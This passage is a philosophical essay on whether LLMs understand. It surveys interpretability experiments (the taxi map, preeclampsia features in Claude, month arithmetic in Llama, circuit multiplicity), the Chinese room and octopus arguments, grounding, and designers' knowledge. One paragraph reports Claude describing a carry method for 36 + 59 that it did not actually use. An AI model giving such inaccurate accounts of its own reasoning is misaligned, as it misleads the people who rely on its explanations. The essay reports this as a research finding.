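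A similar model of taxi rides became the standard counterexample. Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained it on the turns that taxis took between pairs of points in Manhattan. Its turns were nearly always legal. The researchers then drew the map that its routes implied, keeping the real intersections and adding a false street only when a route left no alternative. The resulting map had streets that ran in impossible directions and passed over other streets. To test whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the model's and drew the map again. This second map was much closer to the real one.

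The model also performed badly when the researchers forced it to turn away from its destination three quarters of the time. They concluded that it was "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". In Harvard's *Does AI understand?*, Vafa said the model had no real conception of Manhattan and in effect rebuilt the map at every turn.

These experiments relied on the model's routes. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined its internal states and found a faithful map of Manhattan. By altering those states, they showed that the model used the map to navigate. Its mistakes came from losing track of where it was. On very long trips or after many detours, it marked its own position too weakly, noise built up, and a wrong intersection could become active. The model then made a turn that was illegal at its actual position. We therefore can't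 tell from a model's routes alone whether it has a bad map or has lost track of its position.

Two of the three researchers had already defended an inner-structure account, so a replication by others would be welcome. An earlier result fits their diagnosis but doesn't confirm it. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes a model trained on the same kind of rides with a different objective. The model handled detours better, and its reconstructed map was closer to the real network of 4,580 intersections. Either a better map or better tracking of position could explain the improvement.

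If the new diagnosis is right, the taxi model understands the layout of Manhattan but is much worse at keeping track of a journey through it, a distinction missing from the old verdict.

### From symptoms to a disease

In a 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic looked for connections between features inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They described to the model a 32-year-old woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. Her blood pressure was 162/98 and her liver enzymes were slightly raised. They then asked which symptom a doctor should ask about if the doctor could ask about only one more. Claude's first choice was visual disturbances and its second was protein in the urine. Both are signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy disorder that the prompt had not named.

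Claude might have gone straight from the words in the prompt to this answer, because medical texts that mention the woman's symptoms may often mention disturbed vision nearby. Or it might have gone from the symptoms to preeclampsia and then to its other signs, as a doctor would.

The researchers replaced parts of the network with units called features, each of which tended to represent one thing. They calculated how much each feature contributed to later ones, then cut millions of links down to the few that contributed most. The main path ran through features for preeclampsia. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders, a competing diagnosis, were also active.

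Then they suppressed the preeclampsia feature, and Claude's first choice changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis. Without this step, they couldn't have ruled out that the feature was active during the calculation but contributed nothing to it. We would also hope to see this change from a doctor who had just ruled out preeclampsia.

The result comes from one prompt on one model, now two years old. The diagram of links is approximate, and whatever it fails to capture goes into error terms that nobody can interpret. Queloz and Beckmann think the result justifies trust only for this type of diagnosis in this type of case. The result also shows only that the model links a disease to its signs, not that it grasps *why* preeclampsia disturbs vision. Bradford Skow, who required a grasp of how acid turns litmus paper red, would require more than that link.

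### Eight months after June

The clearest cases of a procedure come from arithmetic. Nanda's team trained a tiny network to add on a loop of 113 numbers, where 112 is followed by 0. On this loop, 55 + 71 is 13, because 126 is 13 more than a full circuit of 113. At first the network memorised its examples and failed on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

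When the researchers analyzed the network's internals, they found that it represented each number as an angle on a circle. To add two numbers, it added their angles. It didn't need a separate step to subtract 113, because 126 steps around a circle of 113 steps end at the same point as 13 steps.

One circle is not precise enough. The network gives each possible answer *c* a score of

cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) / 113)

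where *a* and *b* are the numbers to add and *k* is the speed at which the circle turns. At *k* = 1 the right answer, 13, scores 1, but 12 and 14 score 0.998. At a speed of, say, *k* = 20, these neighbours drop to 0.44, although 30 now scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five circles at different speeds, and only the right answer does well on all of them.

The same method would work for months. If the twelve months are spaced 30 degrees apart on a circle, June, the sixth month, is at 180 degrees. Moving eight months ahead adds 240 degrees, for a total of 420. That is one full turn plus 60 degrees, which is the position of February, the second month. LLMs do represent months in a circle, so researchers had good reason to expect the models to add months this way.

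Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights, does something else. It turns June into 6, adds in ordinary base ten, and only then goes back to the calendar:

June + 8 months → 6 + 8 = 14 → February

The adding step also uses circles, but their periods are 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, which suit decimal numbers, and none is 12. On the circle of 5, 14 falls in the same place as 4, 9 and 19. The circle of 2 excludes 9 and 19 because they are odd, and the circle of 20 separates 14 from 4.

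To test this, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the model's internal state from one question into another. When they copied it from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they copied it from a question whose months added up to 14 into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. If the model had added months on a circle of twelve, the copied state would have contained 2 instead of 14.

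At this step, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in their part of the layer, do most of the computation. Switching them off cut the model's accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that part cut it only to 86%. The model uses the same small circuit for numbers, months, weekdays and hours, and this reuse is a good reason to say that it grasps addition.

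Llama is less reliable with the calendar, answering 82% of the month questions correctly for gaps of up to a year. Even when it gave the wrong month, it had often added correctly. For twenty months after October, for example, the copied state could yield the correct total of 30, but the model then converted 30 to the wrong month. Feucht and colleagues didn't study how the model makes that conversion, and they warn that other models may not add in this way.

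The experiment gives a real example of an unused structure. The circle of months is visible where the model reads the word "June", but absent where it does the addition. A researcher who had stopped after finding the circle would have credited Llama with a method it doesn't use. The same worry arose over the person whose brain encodes Newton's law but who misapplies it.

Defenders of the inner-structure account can reply that the structure must also drive the output, which is why interventions are stronger evidence than probes. Chen and colleagues ask whether this requirement tacitly adds an ability condition. To some extent it does, because a structure that never improved any answer would no longer count as understanding. But the inner-structure account still differs from the ability account, because it would distinguish LOOK-UP from EQUATION even if they gave all the same answers.

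A model's description of its own method may reveal little about the method it used. When Claude is asked for 36 + 59, it works along separate paths at once. One path estimates that the sum is around 92, and another works out from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. The nearest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is correct. But when asked how it got 95, Claude describes the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method works, but Claude didn't use it. A teacher who asks a pupil to explain her working assumes that the explanation and the working are connected, which was not true of this model.

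### Many mechanisms at once

Queloz and Beckmann think such cases are typical. An LLM contains many mechanisms of uneven quality that work in parallel and may help, duplicate or drown out one another. They call this *polyphony* and compare it to a jury in which a new panel comes in each day, reads the notes on the table, adds its own and leaves. Some jurors are experts, and others just count how often a name comes up. The jury has no foreman, but it must give a single verdict on the last day.

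If this is right, one failure is weak evidence of what a model has inside. Researchers found a circuit in language models that correctly judges whether an argument is valid. But the models were less likely to accept a valid argument when it concluded that some apples are institutions, because other mechanisms responded to how absurd it sounded and outweighed the circuit. In a bracket-balancing task, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%. A good circuit may also fail to switch on, or it may start from the wrong information, as when the taxi model had its position wrong. Or the model may have to answer before it can finish the computation.

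One success is also weak evidence, as the film reviews show, and we can't infer much from it about a related task. GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to follow it, which Mancoridis and colleagues took as a sign of merely apparent understanding. Queloz and Beckmann reply that something in the model produced the correct explanation, and that we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the means to apply it were missing or overridden.

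They also warn against dismissing a model as soon as we find a shortcut in it. For example, "somewhere around 92" is a crude guess, but combined with the last digit it gives the exact answer.

The most radical evidence for polyphony comes from Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They worked mainly with GPT-2 and a standard task in which the model reads, for example, "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and has to prefer "Mary" to "John". They searched for a small set of connections that could do this with all the others switched off, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections. The two sets had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, out of roughly 32,500, and each solved every example. The sets shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either set. In a series of twenty searches, only 11 connections appeared in every set.

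Researchers who say they have found "the" circuit for a task may have found one of many. But the two sets of connections were not independent. Removing the first set from the full network lowered accuracy to 46%, about what guessing would give, even though more than nine tenths of the second set remained. Either the few shared connections matter a great deal or the rest of the network interferes.

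A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. Chen, Jin and colleagues found three connections that scored 86.7% on their own. Removing any one of them from the full network made almost no difference, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%. When the search could not use any of the three, it still found good circuits, but only after the researchers split the task in two by the order of the names. They accept that the circuits are real causes of the model's behaviour and object only to treating any one as the sole mechanism.

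Queloz and Beckmann redefine understanding to fit this picture. A model understands what it is doing in a particular case when its output comes from "sound circuitry", meaning internal states and steps that match the relevant structure of the subject closely enough to give reliable answers. The case must activate this circuitry, the model must apply it correctly, and the circuitry must control the output. The circuitry can be a coalition of parts that differs from case to case. Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish the *depth* of an understanding (how accurate and general the circuitry is) from its *hold* (how reliably the circuitry governs what the model does). The taxi model's map was accurate, but its hold was weak on unfamiliar trips.

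This definition can't be used to excuse every failure, provided that anyone who claims a good circuit was present but outweighed has to find that circuit. Researchers found one for the bracket task and the taxi map. Nobody has found one for GPT-4o's broken rhyme, so what lay behind it is still an open question.

Human brains also use many mechanisms in parallel. Psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and neuroscientists have found that different brain structures can perform the same function. If many parallel mechanisms cast doubt on a machine's understanding, they should cast doubt on ours too. Queloz and Beckmann reply that in people the relevant abilities usually go together. Someone who can explain a method can usually apply it and spot mistakes in it, so we can attribute all these abilities to a single understanding. People have to work to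 achieve this unity, as when someone who half remembers Kepler's laws works through them on paper, revising until they are consistent.

The reply is reasonable, but it partly supports the ability account. If people and models both have many mechanisms, people differ from models in how well those mechanisms work together. We knew that people's mechanisms work well together from what people could do, long before anyone looked inside a brain. The difference may also be shrinking. Queloz and Beckmann cite a 2026 study of a model trained to reason in writing before it answers. The version without this training already had internal states for steps such as planning, checking and backtracking. When researchers added a simple program to choose the next step, most of the gap between the two versions closed.

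### The verdict on current models

Under the inner-structure account, an LLM's understanding has to be judged one model and one task at a time. Llama-3.1-8B understands the addition of small numbers but has a weaker grasp of the calendar. Claude 3.5 Haiku connected one patient's symptoms to preeclampsia in the right way. The film reviewer did not understand its reviews. Each of these conclusions is only as reliable as the experiment behind it.

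The evidence is much thinner for the strongest models of late 2026, because nearly all of these findings come from smaller or older models and current methods explain only part of what any large network does. Queloz and Beckmann treat the small models as proof that networks of this type *can form* sound circuitry, and they cite research suggesting that larger ones tend to generalise better. Developers also increasingly publish some evidence about a model's internal features when they release it. When one of the strongest models proves a new theorem, this is strong evidence that its internal procedures are good. But we don't yet know what those procedures are, and on this account the understanding consists in them.

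By the same standard, Feucht and colleagues understand how Llama gets from June to 14, because they can describe that step. Nobody has yet described how it gets from 14 to February.

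## Understanding as contact with the world or conscious experience

Llama-3.1-8B can add eight months to June, but it learned the word "June" from text and has never experienced the month. Some people think such a model can't understand what it is talking about, however good its answers and circuits are. They argue either that its words lack the right connection to the things they name or that it has no experience of those things. The most famous argument of this kind predates LLMs and was written with much simpler programs in mind.

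### The man in the room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man is served a badly burned hamburger and storms out of the restaurant without paying. A program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, because it had a stored "script" of what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts concluded that the program literally understood the story and that it explained how people understand stories. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, called this position "strong AI" and set out to refute it. He thought his argument worked equally well against Eliza, SHRDLU (a program that followed typed instructions about toy blocks) and any other program.

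Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. Rules in English, which are the program, tell him which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to which others, going only by their shapes. Unknown to him, one batch is a restaurant script, another is a story, and a third contains questions about the story. He becomes so good at following the rules that his answers match a native speaker's. From outside the room, they look as good as his answers to questions about English stories, but he understands only the English stories.

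The argument runs as follows:

1. If running a certain program is enough for understanding Chinese, then whoever or whatever runs it understands Chinese.
2. The man in the room runs the program.
3. He doesn't understand Chinese.
4. So running the program is not enough. The rules could be those of any program, so no program is enough by itself.

To explain what is missing, Searle takes it as a fact that brains produce "intentionality", the property of being about something, as a thought about hamburgers is about hamburgers. If brains don't do this just by running a program, a machine that understands must have causal powers equal to the brain's. Searle doesn't identify these powers. He thinks machines can understand, since we are machines ourselves, but he leaves open whether a machine made of other materials could, which he compares to asking whether photosynthesis could happen without chlorophyll.

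Critics had told Searle that understanding comes in degrees and kinds, and that whether something understands is sometimes a matter of decision rather than fact. He agreed, but thought clear cases were enough for his argument. He understood stories in English, less well in French, even less well in German, and not at all in Chinese. His car and his adding machine understood nothing. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, but if Schank's program understood only in that sense, Searle thought the question would not be worth discussing. He held that the program had no understanding at all. In a note, he added that understanding normally implies both having certain mental states and getting things right, but that he was asking only about the states, so a better test score would not have changed his mind.

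### A different system or a different definition

The best-known objection, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that the man is only one part of a larger system, which understands Chinese even though he doesn't. The system also includes the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols. This "systems reply" leaves the room and the definition of understanding unchanged, but applies the definition to the whole system instead of the man. Searle answers by imagining that the man memorises the rules and does all the work in his head. The man now contains the whole system and still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either.

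That conclusion rests on the doubtful assumption that no part of a man can understand something he doesn't. A Mac can't run Windows software directly, but it can run a program that imitates a Windows PC, and the imitation can run that software even though it exists entirely inside the Mac. Searle considered whether the man might contain two subsystems, one for each language. He replied that the English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". But the two sides dispute whether that is all the Chinese subsystem knows. If asked in Chinese what a hamburger is, it will give a good answer. Searle accuses his opponents of assuming that the system understands, but they can object that he assumes the opposite.

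Searle's point about his stomach is better. The stomach also takes something in, processes it and puts something out, and at some level of description it runs a program. If that is enough for understanding, the stomach understands too. A supporter of the inner-structure account can answer that nothing in a stomach corresponds to restaurants or customers. Whether anything in the rulebook does depends on the rules, which Searle leaves open. She would side with Searle if the rules were just Block's list of conversations, but not if they kept track of who had ordered what and whether he had eaten it. LLMs are closer to a rulebook that keeps track of such things. As Nonzero's *Yes, AIs 'understand' things* explains, an LLM uses an internal map on which "shoe" lies nearer to "boot" than to "tree", and nothing in Searle's story gives the man such a map.

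Some supporters of the systems reply said that the system understands Chinese, though not as a native speaker does, because it doesn't know that the story is about restaurants. Changing the definition of understanding this way protects the system from Searle's argument, but it also gives up the claim he was attacking, that programs understand in the way people do.

The "robot reply" is instead to put the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs, so that its symbols have some connection with hamburgers. Searle first points out that this concedes that shuffling symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and goes on matching shapes. His opponents can still repeat that the robot, not the man inside it, understands.

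Another reply changes the program so that it copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines a man who reproduces the same pattern by opening and closing valves in a huge network of water pipes, and says that neither the man nor the pipes understand anything. Because the pipes match the brain in every formal respect, Searle has to rely heavily on the brain's unnamed causal powers.

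Two further replies change the standard. The first is Turing's point that we judge other people by their behaviour too. Searle answers that the issue is what we attribute to people, not how we know they have it. The second is that future engineers may build devices with whatever causal powers the brain has. Searle accepts this, but objects that "strong AI" would then mean anything that artificially produces a mind, rather than the precise claim that minds are programs.

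### The octopus and the bear

Searle's argument is about running a program, whatever its origin. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, make a narrower argument about what a program can learn from text. They call the observable side of language its *form*, which includes marks on a page, bytes and movements of the mouth. Meaning is a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions and I the set of things that speakers want to get across or get done. M pairs each expression with the intentions it can be used to convey, and to understand an expression is to work out the intention from it. The intentions usually concern something outside language. "Open the window!" is about a window. A system trained only to predict text sees many members of E but never sees I, so Bender and Koller conclude that it has no way to learn which goes with which. More text wouldn't help, because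 it is only more form.

They build on what Stevan Harnad called the symbol grounding problem. Someone who knows no Chinese can't learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, because each definition leads only to more Chinese words.

In Bender and Koller's example, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by undersea telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", since B often wrote that. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to turn them into a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus must fail at this point because it can't connect "bear" or "stick" with anything.

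Bender and Koller tried the question on GPT-2, which had been trained only on text. One reply advised punching the bear and running to the store, and another said to hold the sticks overhead until "your heart will stop". GPT-2 also completed "Three plus five equals" with seven, six, ten and five. They argued that this sum was beyond any pure language model.

They were wrong about the sum. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues reported that GPT-3, which had also learned only by predicting text, got every two-digit addition in their test right after seeing some worked examples. A current chatbot can also give advice about the bear. It will tell A not to run, to make herself look large, and to keep the sticks pointed at the bear. Millière and Buckner report that leading LLMs can converse on almost any topic and reliably pass short Turing tests.

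This doesn't refute the whole argument. The octopus had read one couple's messages, while an LLM has read a large part of the web, including advice from people who have encountered bears. Current chatbots also differ from the systems Bender and Koller defined, because they explicitly exempted training that goes beyond form, such as training with photographs, records of whether a conversation succeeded, or computer code accompanied by tests of what it should output. Their remaining claim is that a system trained *purely* on text has learned only a reflection of meaning. But they also predicted that such a system would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. As models pass more of the proposed tests, the claim depends more on the definition of meaning and less on anything we can observe.

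Their evidence from children is also weaker than it looks. Babies who briefly played with a Mandarin speaker learned to tell Mandarin sounds apart, but babies who heard Mandarin on television or radio did not. This suggests that infants need to interact with people to learn a language. LLMs have learned grammar without such interaction, so we can't infer what machines need from what infants need.

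### Contact through other people's words

An LLM may already be connected to the world through the people who wrote its training text. According to Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, a name refers to something because a chain of speakers links its present use to the occasion when somebody first gave the name. A woman who knows only that Feynman was a physicist still refers to Feynman when she uses his name. Millière and Buckner describe how Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extend this to LLMs. The people who wrote "bear" were mostly writing about bears, so a model that uses the word may refer to bears too.

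Kripke also required each speaker to intend to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether LLMs intend anything. Some philosophers think that a model's design can substitute for this intention, because developers build the model to continue past usage. Others drop the condition and say that mechanical repetition can pass a reference on. Neither answer easily covers new names, such as those a model invents for parts of a picture it has just drawn with keyboard characters.

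Even if a model's words refer, the model may not understand them. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, objects that a model that had learned only that a capital letter often follows a full stop would have the same link to its training text as any other model. Inherited reference can explain how a chatbot's sentence about bears is about bears, but not why the chatbot understands the sentence better than a photocopier would.

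Some philosophers therefore credit a model with understanding only if it has learned from human feedback. Søgaard imagines a text-trained model that is already so good at conversation that the feedback leaves every weight unchanged. On their view, the model would understand after the feedback but not before, although the two versions were identical. He calls this absurd. A defender of the requirement could reply that origin sometimes matters, since even a perfect forgery of a banknote is not money. But a perfect copy of a bridge carries traffic as well as the original, and when we ask whether a doctor or a chatbot understands medicine, we usually want to know what we can rely on it for.

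William Rapaport denies that a system has to reach outside itself to understand. Rapaport (2000) argues that semantics, the study of how symbols relate to their meanings, can become a study of relations among symbols if the meanings are treated as symbols too. A person's brain represents both the word "apple" and the sight of an apple as patterns of firing neurons, so it can link them internally. His best-known example is a Korean scholar who knows no English and reads Shakespeare only in translation, yet writes essays that impress English-speaking experts. It would be odd to say that he doesn't understand Shakespeare. Jahren (1990), in *Can semantics be syntactic?*, objects that such arguments convince only people who already accept strong AI. The scholar also learned his first language among people and things, whereas the man in the room has no such experience with Chinese. Rapaport (2026),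 in *Has AI Succeeded?*, allows that LLMs may not be intelligent, and thinks it matters more whether we treat them as if they were.

A version of the same disagreement concerns the word "shehnai", the name of an Indian wind instrument. The computer scientist Christopher Manning says that someone who is told a shehnai is like an oboe learns part of the word's meaning without ever seeing one, and that LLMs learn meanings in the same way. Durt replies in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* that this works for people only because they already understand "oboe". He says that LLMs have only a word's *co-text*, the text around it, and not its wider context in people's lives, though he grants that co-text makes up for the missing context remarkably well.

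Søgaard offers evidence that relations among words carry more information than this suggests. When one model learns from English text and another from German, each forms a kind of map in which related words are close together. The two maps have such similar shapes that researchers can line them up and read off a bilingual dictionary without having any translations beforehand. Maps of words also resemble maps that other models have learned from pictures. So the pattern of relations among words narrows down what they stand for. In these experiments, however, researchers line up the maps, not the models themselves, and Søgaard says that the results support only a weak kind of reference, to another representation of the world and not to the world itself. Bender and Koller had already acknowledged that if translation systems trained without paired texts became as accurate as those trained with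 them, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, unless accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

Multimodal models, which handle pictures or sound as well as text, make the connection more direct. In Nonzero's example, a person points a phone at an apple and asks what it is, and the chatbot identifies it and can go on to suggest desserts. The octopus could not have picked a coconut out of a pile, and Bender and Koller used questions about photographs, such as how many dogs are jumping, to show what a text-only system lacks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that also carry out actions, observe the effects, such as a crash in a program they have written, and adjust what they do next.

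Searle and Durt would still deny that a computer with a camera understands, since the camera only supplies it with more symbols. But the optic nerve only supplies the brain with electrical pulses, so this can't be a sufficient reason to deny understanding. Millière and Buckner discuss a view on which cameras are neither necessary nor sufficient. What matters on this view is whether training has selected internal states to track facts about the world, and rewarding a text-only model for factual accuracy might select such states.

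### What experience would add

On the most demanding view, understanding requires conscious experience, which even a robot with good sensors and a good history might lack. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a tickle. An LLM can use the word but has never had the sensation, and on this view, understanding a tickle means connecting the word with the sensation, not just with other words.

The requirement of conscious experience is most plausible for love, grief and pain. Suppose a chatbot writes an excellent guide to bereavement, and a widow who reads it says the chatbot doesn't understand what she is going through. She may be right even if she can't find a mistake in the guide. She knows what it is like to wake up and remember the death, and someone who has never lost anybody may not know this however much he has read. But a counsellor who has never been bereaved may know better than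 the widow how long the worst of grief tends to last and when it becomes dangerous. They understand different things about grief, and only the widow's understanding clearly requires experience. It is hard to say what experience would add to an understanding of long division or the tax code.

Searle says that love and pain are neither harder nor easier for a computer than thinking, because a program only simulates any of them, and nobody expects a simulated rainstorm to leave us drenched. But simulating addition produces a real sum. Pain may be more like rain than like addition, in which case the same conclusion won't hold for both pain and arithmetic.

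It is less clear whether Searle required consciousness for understanding. His 1980 paper mentions consciousness only in passing, though thirty years later he said the Chinese room argument was about "consciousness or intentionality". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, people who reject his link between consciousness and intentionality can hold that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness, or that a robot could be conscious without understanding language.

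Others use "understanding" to mean the feeling of *getting it* when a proof or a joke suddenly makes sense. This feeling is a poor guide to understanding, as Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), a series of twelve studies. In the first, 16 Yale graduate students rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 everyday devices and similar items. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of these worked, such as a zip, a flush toilet or a helicopter, and rated themselves again. They gave a third rating after a question that only someone with a good grasp could answer, such as how a helicopter goes from hovering to flying forwards.

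The ratings fell after the students tried to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth, and they found it again with undergraduates and for natural phenomena such as tides. General overconfidence doesn't explain it, because ratings dropped much less, or not at all, when people had to name capital cities, retell the plots of films or describe how to carry out a familiar procedure. People seem especially bad at judging whether they know how something works, which is the kind of knowledge most people mean by understanding.

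These results show that someone can feel that she understands how a zip works when she doesn't, so the feeling isn't enough. They don't show that the feeling is unnecessary, but a person can solve an equation correctly without it, and few teachers would mark her down. The results have no bearing on the widow, whose claim rests on having grieved rather than on feeling that she understands.

### Who meets the demanding standards

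No test of behaviour could show that a machine meets Searle's standard. He admits that we would credit a robot with understanding if it behaved just like a person, but says we should stop once we learn that it runs a program. We can't test its physical make-up either, because nobody knows which of the brain's powers matter. On his view, current AI systems understand nothing, not even the mathematics they have proved. Human experts and beginners all have brains with the right powers, so we can't use the standard to judge which of two doctors understands a disease better.

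Contact with the world is easier to check than conscious experience. We can inspect a model's training data, show it an apple, or give it a task in which it has to detect that its first attempt failed. Current multimodal systems have the kind of contact that Bender and Koller found missing, at least with things a camera can record, though they still misjudge some simple pictures. A text-only model has contact only through the people who wrote its training text. Many human experts are in a similar position, since historians know Julius Caesar only through records and astronomers know black holes only through instruments. If this gives experts enough contact to understand their subjects, it is hard to explain why text and photographs could never give a machine enough. If it doesn't, humans can't understand much of history or astronomy either.

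We have no agreed test for conscious experience. A chatbot trained on millions of descriptions of grief will describe grief convincingly whether or not it feels any, so its reports are weak evidence either way. If understanding requires consciousness, we don't know whether any current system understands anything. Human experts are conscious, but they often lack experience of the thing they study. Most cancer specialists, for example, have never had cancer. If understanding something required knowing what it is like to be that thing, no engineer could understand a language model, however much she learned about its weights.

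## Whether developers understand a model because they designed it

Under a far more lenient standard, engineers understand a model because they designed it. The philosopher William McNeill (2022) remarks in *AI3SD Video*, a recorded conference talk, that we know everything that goes on inside a neural network. Its designers usually know the training data and method too. McNeill finds it puzzling that leading designers still call their own systems opaque, meaning that they don't know some of the steps that matter.

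Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, think that designers who call their networks black boxes are wrong. They argue that we know a network's structure, because people designed and built it, and that we also know its purpose and the mathematical function it has to approximate, meaning which outputs should go with which inputs. They compare talk of black boxes to "mysterianism", the view that nobody can understand the human mind, and call such talk "inappropriate at best and malicious at worst" when the subject is a machine that people made.

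Sripada (2026), in *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, uses "mysterianism" in a weaker sense, for a state of near-total bewilderment about how the mind works. A person can be bewildered by something today and still expect to understand it in ten years. Most researchers who say they don't understand LLMs mean it in this weaker sense, so comparing their view to a doctrine of permanent mystery is unfair. But Guest and colleagues also reject the modest claim that we don't *yet* know how networks work, citing their list of what we do know.

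### What the designers know

The list is accurate but incomplete. Even Gyges accepts nearly all of it in *Do we understand how neural networks work?*, though he thinks we don't understand them in most of the ways that matter. A network is a stack of matrices, which are grids of numbers. Training adjusts the numbers towards a goal that somebody wrote down, using a method that anyone who remembers calculus can follow. The standard also requires more than having run the training code, since anyone can download a training program and start it without knowing what it does.

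What developers know from designing a model can explain some of what it does. Gyges gives the example of an argument between Alice and Bob in the training text. To predict the next line well, a model has to keep track of who is speaking and what each tends to say, so we can expect a good LLM to represent people and their traits even without looking inside it. Dragonevskiy's proof that training on text can leave a model with inconsistent answers also started from the training goal alone.

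It is harder to claim that developers know the function. We can write it down for the small network that adds on a loop of 113 numbers. An LLM is trained to predict the next word in human writing, and nobody can write that function down, because we know it only through examples. A network can also match all its examples and still compute a different function from the one its designers had in mind. The model that sorted film reviews by the actors' names had a known structure, a known purpose and correct labels to learn from, but its designers could not have learned from any of these that it was using the names.

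Guest and colleagues argue that experts can understand these models and still be surprised by them, because all computational systems, "from pendulums to databases", do things that we can't predict or control. Their example is a double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another. Two swings that start from almost the same position soon look completely different, so nobody can forecast the motion for long. Yet physicists can write down the equations, and it would be strange to say they don't understand it. Similarly, a programmer may know exactly how a database searches its records but not know what a given search will return.

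Understanding doesn't require prediction, but experts on pendulums and experts on networks lack different abilities. A physicist whose forecasts of a pendulum fail can say why they fail, and she can answer what-if questions, such as how the highest swing would change if she released the pendulum from lower down. An engineer can reproduce a network's output exactly by running it again with the same input and the same random choices, but she often can't say why it gave that output, or what it would have given if some fact in the training data had been different. By Woodward's test, the physicist can explain the pendulum's behavior, while the engineer may only be able to calculate the network's output.

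Guest and colleagues also complain that claims that models are mysterious don't use "understanding" as a technical term. Henry (2026) gives an example that supports this in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*. At a university event in November 2026, the physicist Barak Shoshany asked the audience which of several groups "fully understands" how models like GPT or Claude work. The answer on his slide was that no one does, because AIs are black boxes. Henry, who gave a talk the same day arguing that AI is *not* a black box, agreed that no one fully understands these models but thought the slide conflated two claims. The first is that we can't look inside a model. This is true for a customer who sends text to a company's servers and gets text back, but anyone who has the weights can read the model's internal state layer by layer. The second is that we haven't finished making sense of what we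 see there, which is normal in a young field.

If the question is whether developers "fully" understand a model, the answer is almost certain to be no. Henry mentions *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Scientists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s, but they still argue about what the wiring does. Henry's point is that this doesn't make the worm a black box, but the example is also a reason not to assume that people understand a system because they know its structure.

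Aspirin may be a fairer comparison than the worm, which nobody designed. The chemists who first sold aspirin in 1899 knew its molecular structure, how to make it and what it was for. John Vane did not show until 1971 that it works by blocking the production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and fever. In 1950, chemists already had the equivalent of most of what Guest and colleagues list, but it would not have been mysticism to say that nobody understood how aspirin relieves pain.

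### A white box

Hill, in *Bigger than a Blackbox*, defends the designers' knowledge in another way. She was responding to the computer scientist Matt Welsh, who had written in 2023 that nobody understands how large AI models work. Hill asks what it would mean to understand one. If a network recognises dogs in pictures, she argues, we have no reason to expect it to contain units that stand for a wet nose, ears or fur, so failing to find them doesn't make the network mysterious. We may ourselves recognise dogs by their gait or the tilt of their head, and only say that we go by the nose.

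Our concepts may also be poor. Europeans once explained personality by the balance of blood, phlegm and two kinds of bile, but nobody would now expect a network trained to judge character to have a unit for phlegm. Hill compares the search for a "wet nose" unit to the opening question in Twenty Questions, which asks whether something is animal, vegetable or mineral. Those categories are useful in the game, but they aren't fundamental divisions of the universe. She concludes that deep learning is a "complex data-gobbling number-crunching white box", and that it looks mysterious only when we try to force its results into familiar concepts.

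This is a good reason not to treat unfamiliar internal states as a sign of anything strange, but it doesn't show that we know what those states are. The Othello model sorted discs by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was, not by colour. Hill would expect such unfamiliar categories, but the researchers still learned something about the model when they found them. They could already see every number in the model before the discovery, as a white box in Hill's sense allows.

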